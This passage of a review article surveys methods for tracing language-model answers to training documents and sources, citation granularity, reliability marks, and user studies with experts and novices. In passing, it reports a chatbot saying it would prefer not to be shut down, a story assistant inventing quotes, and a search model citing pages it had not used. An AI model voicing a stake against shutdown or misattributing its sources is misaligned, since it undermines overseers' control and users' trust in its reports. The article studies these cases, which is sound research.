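3. **Fetch the documents.** It retrieves up to ten for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** Overlapping matches become one highlight, and multiple excerpts from one document become one entry.
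5. **Rank.** A standard text-search formula called BM25 orders the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

The search is fast because the program sorts the training text in advance and can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. On 98 conversations, the first three steps averaged 4.46 seconds.

Influence functions estimate whether a document made an answer more likely, whereas OLMoTrace checks only whether the document and the answer share wording. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there or from another text, or it may have put together this common phrase by itself. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of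 the answer.

They also warn against treating the matching texts as supporting evidence. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system found the same words in OLMo's training data. But a page saying "It is a myth that the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" would match just as well. The match is still useful for fact-checking, because it gives the user a page to read and often the address of the original website.

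Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, so a long piece of code matches only in short fragments, which many files share. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token pieces. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly each method ranked the true source.

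*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Exact matches are therefore almost no help in explaining the decision. A decision contains few words to copy, so training texts could have had a large effect on it without leaving many matches.

### Finding the source of a fact

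A document can contain a fact without having much influence on an answer that states it. Grosse and colleagues found that a training passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a passage that names George Washington before mentioning his office may therefore have an influence score near zero, even though a reader would see that it supports the answer.

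Documents can also influence a model to state a fact without stating it themselves. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found such documents when it traced facts stated by a model with 8 billion weights through C4, a large collection of web pages. Its method, TrackStar, beat earlier gradient-based methods at finding both influential documents and documents that state the fact. But BM25, a text-search method that doesn't use the model, was still better at finding documents that state the fact. The gap between these documents and the influential ones was narrower for better models, so it may be smaller today.

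Text search can find a document on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. To test for this, *DataDignity* (2026) trains models further on a special set of documents, then adds decoys that cover the same subjects but omit the crucial facts. It also disguises some of the questions, for example with role-play or irrelevant text. On the disguised questions, its trained ranking model put the right document in the top ten an average of 13.2 percentage points more often than the best alternative did. These results show how well a method finds the document that supports an answer, but not whether removing that document would have changed the answer.

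In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual question by asking how seeing the answer would change the model's predictions of its training data. They briefly train the model towards the answer and, separately, away from it, then measure which training texts become easier or harder to predict. The method works on training texts of any size, so the unit could be a paragraph instead of a document. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence.

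These methods for tracing answers to training texts all need access to the training data, which most companies keep secret. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that a model may contain information from a proprietary source that nobody can cite. An outsider can use OLMoTrace on OLMo, but not on a commercial model unless its owner provides the service.

### What the whole document adds and leaves out

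Training documents can reveal patterns that highlighting words in the input can't. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) studied a model that answers yes-or-no questions. For "is the gut the same as the stomach?", one influential training example was "is the gut the same as the small intestine?" Comparing the two suggests that the model reacts to the form of the question.

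Document-level explanations can also show which precedents a model relies on. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) used influence functions on models that predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. The models relied mainly on what the paper calls applied precedent, while judges use a much wider range of precedent. A model could predict many rulings correctly and still reveal little about the legal reasoning behind them.

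How much training documents add to an explanation depends on the task. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) found that influence functions and word highlights largely agreed on sentiment analysis, where individual words carry much of the meaning, but disagreed on natural language inference. The paper suggests that influence functions may be better suited to such complex tasks, although disagreement alone can't show which method is right.

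When an explanation cites a whole document, the reader has to find the part that mattered. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this on film reviews that included a rating such as "8/10". When they replaced the ratings with extreme ones that contradicted the review, the classifier's label flipped 38% of the time, so it was clearly using the ratings. They then counted how often a rating appeared among the top five words that each method produced.

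| Method | Reviews where a rating reached the top five |
| --- | --- |
| Influential training reviews, all words counted equally | 0% |
| Highlighted words in the new review | 64% to 78% |
| Highlighted words in selected training reviews | 48% to 99% |

The ranges cover different versions of each method. Highlighting words inside the training reviews can work very well, but the results depend heavily on the version used. In a small study with NLP researchers, Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found that combining documents and highlights worked better than either alone.

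Grosse and colleagues can also divide a passage's influence among its tokens, but the result is easy to misread. The display highlights the token *before* the one the model was learning to predict, so if "George" matters in "President George Washington", the highlight falls on "President". They could use the highlighting to find the important part of a passage, but learned little from whether a single token's score was positive or negative.

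Sometimes the connection seems to lie in a passage's theme rather than in any particular word. In one example, a chatbot says it would prefer not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the training passages with the highest influence scores only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response, and one was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. A person can see the common theme, but the influence score doesn't confirm that the theme made the passage influential.

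### Similar cases and highlighted words in tests with people

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A simple classifier that counts words was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. In the similar-case conditions, participants saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data. In the word conditions, they saw the ten most important words highlighted. The table covers the version that used darker shading for more important words.

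| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and shaded words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without the label, shaded words improved accuracy slightly but similar reviews made no significant difference. The gap between the two was not significant either (p = 0.069). Participants who saw similar reviews without a label took the longest of any group, averaging 14.4 minutes, about three minutes more than the overall average.

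These results don't show that either explanation helped people judge when to believe the classifier. Someone who accepted every label would have scored about 87%, better than any group, so anything that made people follow the classifier more often would have raised their accuracy. Even randomly highlighted words had that effect on how often participants followed it. Participants shown either similar reviews or shaded words followed correct labels somewhat more than incorrect ones, but neither difference was significant.

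Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output, and chose examples so that participants couldn't succeed just by guessing the correct label. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses from 39 test sessions. Some tests used sentences from film reviews, and others used tables of personal data for predicting income. Participants predicted either the output for a new input or how the output would change after an edit. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw LIME's word scores (or column scores, for the personal data) or prototypes, with 95% confidence intervals.

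| Tests included | LIME | Similar case (prototype) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, both kinds of prediction | +1.0 ± 9.6 points | +3.7 ± 9.7 points |
| Personal data, both kinds of prediction | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| New inputs, both kinds of data | +5.7 ± 9.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 |
| Edited inputs, both kinds of data | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |

Neither method clearly helped with film reviews. The prototype's one significant result (p = 0.032) combines text with personal data, and it is one of 20 comparisons, among which one false positive would be unsurprising. The prototype explanations could also include highlighted words, and they explained a different model than LIME did, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing a document instead of words.

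Later evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 26 people thought aloud while classifying biographies and predicting incomes. They over-relied on the AI less with similar cases than with feature scores, and with similar cases they did better than either people or the AI alone. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals, similar cases were also better for noticing errors. But Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which similar cases were worse than feature scores at helping people rely on the AI appropriately.

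The type of example may explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues showed two similar training cases with both the AI's prediction and the correct answer, so participants could see when the AI had been wrong about a similar case. Lai and Tan's participants always saw one genuine and one fake review, which didn't show whether the AI had made such mistakes. But Chen and colleagues' sample was small, and 73% of the participants either used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts.

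## Citations and reliability marks in generated answers

Many chatbots and AI search tools add numbered links to the sentences they write. A link can mean that the page supports the sentence, or that the page led the model to write it. Both are often true, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose someone asks a model how long a film is, and the prompt includes several web pages about it. The model answers "about two hours". One page gives the running time as 118 minutes, which supports the answer. But if the model had already learned the running time in training, it would have given the same answer without the page. Another page says the *sequel* lasts two hours. If the model misread that page, it caused the answer without supporting it.

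Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested a system whose cited sources couldn't have influenced its answers. GPT-4 wrote each answer without seeing any sources, and a Google service then searched for passages that supported the sentences. They also tested Google's Gemini in August and September 2024, when Google acknowledged that the pages Gemini cited weren't necessarily the ones it had used.

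A reader who only wants to know how long the film is needs a page that supports the answer. Someone investigating why the model gave a wrong running time needs to find the cause, which may also lie in the training data. Tracing it there requires other methods, such as influence functions.

### How ContextCite looks for the cause

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite in 2024 to estimate how much each part of a supplied text contributed to an answer. Like LIME, it removes random selections of units and fits a linear formula to the results, but the units are usually sentences. The model doesn't write a new answer for each version of the text. Instead, ContextCite calculates the probability p that the model would write the original answer, and converts it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It then chooses the formula that makes this total as small as possible:

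Σ [ln(p / (1 − p)) − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ]² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The outer sum runs over the versions of the text. In each version, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't. The sentence's score is wᵢ, and b is a constant. The last term penalises large scores and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This assumption reduces the computation needed, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues got good estimates from as few as 32 versions of a text.

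Suppose two of the supplied sentences give the film's running time. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Sentences present | Probability of the answer | Log odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| Either one alone | 0.80 | +1.4 |
| Both | 0.90 | +2.2 |

Removing one sentence from the full text lowers the log odds by only 0.8, because the other sentence still gives the running time. ContextCite also tests versions where the other sentence is already missing. If all four combinations count equally and there is no penalty, each sentence scores 2.2.

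A score doesn't show whether a sentence supports the answer. The page about the sequel could score highly, and a correct sentence that repeats information the model learned in training could score close to zero. A high score for a sentence that doesn't support the answer can still be useful, because it suggests that the model misread the sentence. ContextCite also needs the model's probability for an answer that has already been written, which many commercial services don't provide.

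### Which levels citations use

A citation connects part of an answer to a source passage. The citation level is the size of that passage.

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on language models that write text with supporting evidence. The evidence was a whole document in 43% of the papers, a paragraph in 40%, a sentence in 12% and a token in 2%. Work on sentences and tokens started later but was growing faster. Evidence at these two levels may be more common now, because the search was done in February 2025 and found only five papers from that year. The figures describe research, and the products people use may differ.

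Most of the approaches drew on outside sources. Of those approaches, 58% found the sources before the model wrote its answer and 18% found them afterwards, when the sources could no longer influence it.

### Larger passages get better scores

Researchers often favour citations to short passages because they leave the reader less to search through. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can cite such passages well. They gave four models, with 8 to 120 billion weights, 585 questions or tasks based on long documents. They divided the documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked the models to cite chunks to support the claims in their answers. The models always received the full text, so only the size of the chunks changed.

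Another language model judged the citations in two ways. Precision is the share of the cited chunks that contain something relevant to the claim. Recall is 1 if all the cited text together fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Larger chunks have an advantage because two chunks of eight sentences provide 16 sentences of evidence, while two single sentences provide two. Wang and colleagues therefore compared chunk sizes only among claims with a similar number of cited sentences. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

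| Sentences cited for the claim | Smallest chunk compared | F1 | Best chunk | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3 | 1 sentence | 0.51 | 2 sentences | 0.59 |
| 4–7 | 1 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 8–15 | 1 | 0.37 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 16–31 | 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 32–63 | 4 | 0.50 | 32 | 0.69 |

The main analysis covers the last four rows for each of the four models, which makes 16 combinations. The best chunk size was never the smallest. It was 4 or 8 sentences in 12 combinations and 16 or 32 in the other four, with a median gain of 40% over the smallest chunk. Answer accuracy changed little, by between −2.3% and +4.4%, when the models switched from single sentences to the chunk size that was best for their citations.

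In one of the paper's examples, a model answered a question correctly but cited only the sentence that named the person involved, Alberic III. The relationship the question asked about was in the sentences that followed. A three-sentence chunk would have included everything the reader needed.

The best chunk size also depended on the task. When Llama-3.3-70B cited 16 to 31 sentences, chunks of four worked best for questions that combine facts from separate Wikipedia articles. Chunks of 16 worked best for summaries of government reports, where the evidence tends to come in long passages.

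### How the scoring favours large chunks

Suppose a claim rests on three neighbouring sentences, and a model cites those three and the next five. The number of sentences cited is always eight, but F1 depends on how the researchers have divided the document:

| Chunk size | Chunks cited | Relevant chunks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 sentence | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.55 |
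| 4 sentences | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 8 sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reader gets the same eight sentences each time, but F1 rises from 0.55 to 1. Matching the amount of cited text doesn't prevent this, because precision counts chunks instead of sentences.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that precision is more lenient with large chunks. They reply that recall is measured over all the cited text together, so chunk size can't inflate it, and that recall fell at the largest size in 14 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence against very large chunks. But the case against single sentences requires recall to rise as chunks grow from the smallest size to a medium one. They report such a peak, at eight sentences, for the two largest models when those models cited 16 to 31 sentences. This is stronger evidence than the F1 scores, but it covers only part of the experiment.

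The peak at 4 to 8 sentences also partly reflects which chunk sizes were possible. A claim with 4 to 7 cited sentences has too few for a chunk of eight, so its largest possible chunk is four, and that size came first for all four models. With 8 to 15 cited sentences, the largest chunk is eight, which came first for three of the four models. The best size was therefore the largest one available in 7 of the 12 combinations.

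Sorting claims by the amount of cited text also changes which claims get compared. Suppose a simple claim needs only one sentence of support. With single-sentence chunks, the model can cite just that sentence, and the main analysis excludes claims with only one cited sentence, but with eight-sentence chunks the same claim has eight cited sentences and stays in. For Llama-3.3-70B, the row for 8–15 sentences compares 339 claims for which the model cited at least eight separate sentences with 1,077 claims for which it cited one chunk. The claims in the first group are probably harder to support, because they seem to need at least eight separate sentences.

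Another test avoids this selection problem. Wang and colleagues used half the questions to choose the best chunk size for each of the four datasets, then tested that size on the other half. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences. However, this comparison doesn't control for the amount of cited text, and it uses the same measure of precision.

They also checked the judge by labelling 200 claims themselves without knowing the chunk size. Their F1 scores matched the judge's exactly for 81% of the claims, and this rate was similar for all chunk sizes. But the correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.82 for chunks of one or two sentences and only 0.65 for chunks of 16 or 32. The judge may therefore be less reliable for large chunks.

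These problems make the size of the gain uncertain, but the experiment clearly shows that the chunk size used in a benchmark can affect which model looks best. Among claims with 16 to 31 cited sentences, GPT-OSS-120B ranked last of the four models with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks.

### What finer citations offer the reader

Wang and colleagues didn't measure how long people take to check a citation, and they consider the trade-off between citation quality and the reader's effort an open question. But their results complicate the argument that citing single sentences saves effort. When models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a claim, only 30% to 39% of the sentences were relevant. A reader would have to look up about nine sentences scattered through a document to find the few that were relevant. While labelling claims, the researchers had the impression that they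 often needed to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and that they had to search for the relevant part in citations of 16 or more.

In *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, Cao and Wang (2024) argue for attaching citations to parts of a sentence in the answer. If the invented sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £6 million" has two citations at the end, the reader can't tell which source gives the date and which gives the cost. Putting each citation directly after the fact it supports solves this, even if both citations point to whole documents. Their proposal is therefore compatible with citing source paragraphs.

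Cao and Wang's evidence that readers value citations placed partway through a sentence comes from Wikipedia. In a random sample of 100,000 articles, 85% had at least one such citation, and articles with more views were more likely to have one. But popular articles probably have more text and more editors, either of which could explain the pattern. Cao and Wang didn't test whether readers check these citations faster or more accurately. The models they tested, which are now old, rarely placed citations this way without extra training.

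Worledge and colleagues timed 31 trained online workers as they checked whether the citations in generated answers fully supported each sentence. The answers ranged from collections of quotes to free rewriting. For example, one question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted version consisted of four quotes about the films and their directors, without a yes or no answer. A more concise version answered no and gave each director's nationality, with three citations at the end. The concise version is more useful, but to check it, a reader has to find and combine facts from several quotes.

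Rewording the quotes without removing anything raised the average checking time by more than 40%. Sentences from the system that found its citations after writing its answer took about three times as long to check as quotes did. Citations fully supported only 43% of that system's sentences and 15% of Gemini's. Both systems date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to today's products.

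The experiment varied the wording of the answer but not the size of the cited passage. The researchers chose systems that cite short passages and left out those that cited entire pages, such as Perplexity. Their results suggest that checking is quick when an answer repeats the source's exact words, which supports using short quotes. They don't show whether a reworded claim is easier to check against a sentence or a paragraph. The experiment also used the workers' own verdicts to measure whether a sentence had support, so it can't show how often a quick check was wrong.

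A citation can also cover two levels at once by naming a document and quoting a passage from it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found that models were much better at choosing the right document than at quoting the right passage. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents and 6 for quoting the right passages. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because choosing among about five documents is easier than reproducing a particular passage.

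Many of the quotes were nearly right but had a few wrong words, so Yeginbergen and colleagues tried replacing them with the closest match in the cited document. This raised Qwen3-8B's passage score on general-knowledge questions from 13 to 62. The other model they tested, Gemma-3-12B, also improved on those questions, but its passage score on the biomedical questions fell from 29 to 21. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may copy more accurately.

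### Do people open the sources?

A citation helps only if someone uses it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, watched 26 film-makers, journalists and other storytellers develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from a collection of 162 research documents. Each participant spent 20 minutes with each of two versions of the assistant. Both had numbered badges that opened the cited document. One version also underlined each quote in green, yellow or red to show how closely it matched the source, and clicking the quote opened the document at the right place.

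| Average per person | Badges only | Badges and coloured quotes | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times the pointer rested on a citation | 3.46 | 21.35 | < 0.001 |
| Sources opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.256 |
| Sources viewed for under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | 0.040 |
| Sources viewed for 30 seconds or more | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.069 |

The sixfold rise in the first row came from the coloured underlines, which the other version didn't have and which accounted for 525 of the 555 hovers. The other 30 were on the badges, about 1.2 per person, compared with 3.46 in the version with only badges. The underlines also covered much more of the text than the badges, so some hovers may have been accidental. The number of sources people opened, which is better evidence of checking, didn't rise significantly.

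The colours seem to have directed people's attention. Among 18 participants, a quote with a weaker match got 3.24 hovers on average, compared with 0.86 for a quote with a strong match. That attention was justified, because when Xu and colleagues examined all 84 quotes marked yellow or red, they found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the assistant had invented. They didn't examine the other 1,256 quotes in the same way. A green underline showed only that the words closely matched a source, and an exact quote can still fail to support the claim next to it.

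Trust in the assistant also rose, from 4.58 to 5.11 on a 7-point scale (p = 0.036). But the study compared the two versions on 16 measures, and only the rise in hovers would remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. The coloured version also added clickable quotes and a 3D map of the documents. Few people used the map, but the study still can't isolate the effect of the colours. It also didn't record whether participants noticed the assistant's mistakes.

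### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

The coloured underlines are reliability marks, which are colours, scores or other signs of how likely part of an answer is to be right. These marks also come at different levels. If a sentence gives the wrong year for an event, a mark can flag the year, the phrase that contains it, or the whole answer.

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, compared marks on terms with marks on phrases in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants read a question, an answer containing errors, and a source text that they were told to treat as correct. They saw the answer first without marks, then with the terms or phrases coloured from red to green, with only the doubtful parts coloured, and with a numerical score on every part. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

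| Marks | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 | Ease of checking, experiment 1 | Ease of checking, experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Phrases, all coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Phrases, only doubtful ones coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases, with scores | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Terms, all coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
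| Terms, only doubtful ones coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Terms, with scores | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Every kind of mark raised the average trust rating in the first experiment, although about half of the answer was false and its wording never changed. This could be a warning sign, but it could also be reasonable, because participants were rating their trust in the AI system, and a system that flags its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. The averages stayed below 4, the middle of the scale, so most participants probably still had doubts.

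Do and colleagues suggest that the marks helped people adjust their trust appropriately. Participants who had thought the unmarked answer was accurate trusted the system less after seeing the marks, while those who had noticed errors trusted it more. Some of this shift would happen by chance, since people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one next time. The high-rating groups were also small, with 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. Nobody had to act on the answer, so the experiments didn't measure reliance.

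The two experiments conflict on which level of marking leads to the most trust. Marks on terms led to more trust than marks on phrases in the first experiment, and the reverse was true in the second, with both differences statistically significant. Clutter may be one reason, since the first answer had 10 marked terms and the two answers in the second experiment had 17 and 39. But the second experiment also used different topics, narrower terms and automatically calculated scores, so it is unclear which change mattered. Participants consistently liked phrases with every part coloured, but they were choosing among marks that the researchers had made from known errors. A real scoring program would sometimes mark true statements red and false ones green.

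What a mark measures can matter more than its level. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers work with AI-written code. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability was no better than having no highlights. A token can have a low probability just because there are several good ways to write the same code. When the highlights instead marked the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would change, the programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits.

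Do and colleagues left out scores for whole answers because participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study had found such scores hard to interpret and unhelpful for locating errors. To see why, suppose an answer makes 40 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. The chance that the whole answer is right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Another answer might have 39 claims that are certainly right and one with a 45% chance. Both answers would get the same overall score, but a reader of the second would need to check only one claim, while a reader of the first would have no reason to check any claim before the others.

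A system can also remove doubtful statements instead of marking them. In *Hide or Highlight* (2025), Do and Geyer tested this with 148 people. Participants trusted the system more when it deleted doubtful statements or made them vaguer than when it highlighted them, and they didn't think the answers were worse. That extra trust could still be misplaced, because if the system wrongly deletes a true statement, a reader who sees only the finished answer can't tell that anything is missing.

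A reader's doubt may concern a whole passage or the connection between statements, as well as a single word, phrase or sentence. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything that seemed uncertain in long generated texts and explain why. Some doubted a date, a sentence or a whole passage. Others doubted a connection. One reader, for example, asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. These dates fit the Crab Nebula, where astronomers recorded a supernova in 1054 and found the pulsar it left behind in 1968. Both dates can therefore be right, and marking each one separately wouldn't resolve the apparent contradiction. Readers also hesitated over how much text to highlight.

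Mei and colleagues then built a system, U-Lens, that groups uncertain information into items to check, puts the most important first, and explains why each is doubtful and what the reader could do about it. They compared it with ordinary confidence marks in an experiment with 18 people, who could check only a limited amount. With U-Lens, people checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the task less demanding. The experiment didn't test the grouping, ranking, explanations and suggested actions separately, so it's unclear whether the grouping itself helped.

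## Domain experts and novices compared

People who know a subject can often fill in what an explanation leaves out. The reader who asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968 might not have asked if they had known more astronomy. Similarly, a single highlighted word may be enough for a physician but mean nothing to the patient. If that holds in general, the right level of explanation depends on the reader.

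Studies of experts measure different things, which makes it hard to test the common view that experts want detail and lay users want summaries. Some studies measure whether experts agree with an explanation, for example by comparing it with the text they would have marked themselves. Others measure whether experts like it. Fewer measure whether it helps experts make better decisions, and an expert can agree with an explanation and like it without deciding any better.

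### A quiz game with a computer teammate

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, directly compared experts and novices playing Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears one word at a time, hardest clues first. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong interruption loses five, so the scoring rewards early answers but discourages wild guesses.

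Each player had a computer teammate. It searched Wikipedia pages and old quiz questions for the text most similar to the question so far, and took its answer from the best match. It updated its guess every four words, and the player decided whether to trust it. The screen could show up to three aids:

| Aid | What the player saw | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlights | The words in the question that best matched the retrieved text | Word |
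| Evidence | Excerpts from the training texts behind the top guess | Passage from a training document |
| Guesses | The ten most likely answers, with scores | None, since these are other possible outputs |

The search program uses a simple scoring formula, so the highlights and evidence came directly from its calculations. With a neural network, they would have been approximations, and a bad result could have come from the approximation.

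Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 quiz enthusiasts and 40 online workers, then excluded players who answered very few questions. This left 30 experts, who gave 1,983 answers, and 30 novices, who gave 600. The aids changed at random from question to question. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each combination of aids on accuracy from the player's skill, the difficulty of the question and how early the player answered.

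The most helpful single aid was highlights for experts and evidence for novices. Experts, but not novices, benefited further from seeing highlights and evidence together, when the display highlighted the matching words in both the question and the evidence. For novices, guesses and evidence together helped less than their separate effects would suggest, perhaps because there was too much to read.

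The aids changed novices' timing more than experts'. Novices answered much later than experts without help and at about the same point with it, though still less accurately. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts knew enough to ignore its bad suggestions.

They also suggest that experts use evidence more effectively, because experienced players know when they can safely look away from the question and can tell whether the retrieved text is relevant. This would explain why experts gained from the combination. It explains the ranking less well, since people who use evidence better might be expected to benefit from it most. Another possibility, which the experiment didn't test, is that a few key words are enough to remind an expert of something they already know, while a novice needs a passage that connects those words to an answer.

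One question shows how much depends on what the player already knows. It asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax during the Mexican-American War. The evidence named Thoreau, and an expert could infer *Civil Disobedience* from that. All three experts who answered correctly with the evidence did so before half the question had appeared. Without the evidence, the earliest correct answer came when 72% of the question had appeared.

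The other question described a book with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled *Ad Lectorem*. The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed evidence that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". This strongly supports the guess, since the preface in the question was by someone else. But three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers, so their willingness to overrule the computer hurt them here. Feng and Boyd-Graber think the word "not" confused them.

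The comparison between the groups has several weaknesses:

- Experts played against each other, while novices played alone. A highlight inside the question doesn't require looking away, which matters more in a race, so the competition could explain why highlights came first for experts.
- The regression for novices estimated about 200 separate effects (8 combinations of aids, 30 players, 160 questions and the timing of the answer) from 600 answers. That is about three answers per effect, which makes the novices' ranking uncertain.
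- Evidence adds information from another document, whereas highlights only mark words the player can already see. Novices may have needed the information and not the larger unit.

Quiz enthusiasts are also unusual experts, because they know a lot about many subjects and their answers don't affect anyone's health or liberty.

### Clinicians and highlighted notes

Hospitals label patients' records with standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, partly for billing. Assigning the codes is slow, and a program that suggests them is more useful if it can point to the relevant part of the record.

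Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built CAML, a program that predicts medical codes from summaries of hospital stays that included intensive care. The summaries averaged almost 1,500 tokens and 16 codes each. For each code, CAML uses attention weights to pick the four-word stretch that mattered most. One physician reviewed 100 of the predicted codes. For each, he saw snippets chosen by four methods, with five words of context on either side, and marked those that adequately explained the code, without knowing which method had chosen which snippet.

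| How the method chose the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the official description of the code | 48 | 20 |
| Word weights in a simple classifier | 41 | 18 |
| The strongest signals in a standard neural network | 36 | 13 |

The method in the second row doesn't use any model's reasoning. It searches the record for words that resemble the code's description, yet the physician approved of its choices about as often as CAML's. (Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where it found no matching words, which gave it an advantage.) His approval therefore shows that a snippet was plausible, but not that it was faithful to the model.

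The physician's knowledge did matter for rejecting bad snippets. For a code meaning systolic heart failure, the matching method chose a passage that described the "pulmonary artery systolic pressure" as normal. A lay reader might well accept this passage because it contains the word "systolic", but the physician didn't mark it as informative. The simple classifier chose a passage that reported "systolic dysfunction" on a heart scan, which he marked as highly informative.

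Only one physician judged the explanations, so the small differences between methods mean little. Because all the snippets were about the same size, the study can't show whether he would have preferred a word or a sentence. He was also given the codes being explained and did not have to decide whether they were right.

Physicians may disagree about which level to use. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (2018), three physicians marked the evidence for ICD codes in patients' notes. Two tended to mark keywords, while the third tended to mark sentences. Their markings overlapped by 0.28 on average, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The model's choices overlapped with the physicians' by 0.18.

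The paper attributes the low agreement between physicians partly to this difference in habits. If one person marks a 20-word sentence and another marks three words inside it, their overlap is only 3 words out of 20, or 0.15, although both found the same evidence. But the two physicians who preferred keywords overlapped by only 0.35, so they must often have chosen different words. When physicians disagree this much, a model that matches one closely will match another poorly, so 0.18 looks less bad than it would if they had agreed.

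Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, looked at whether highlighted evidence could make professional coders unnecessary. They report that their system predicted codes more accurately than human coders, but they concluded that using it still took a professional coder's expertise, given the quality of explanations at the time.

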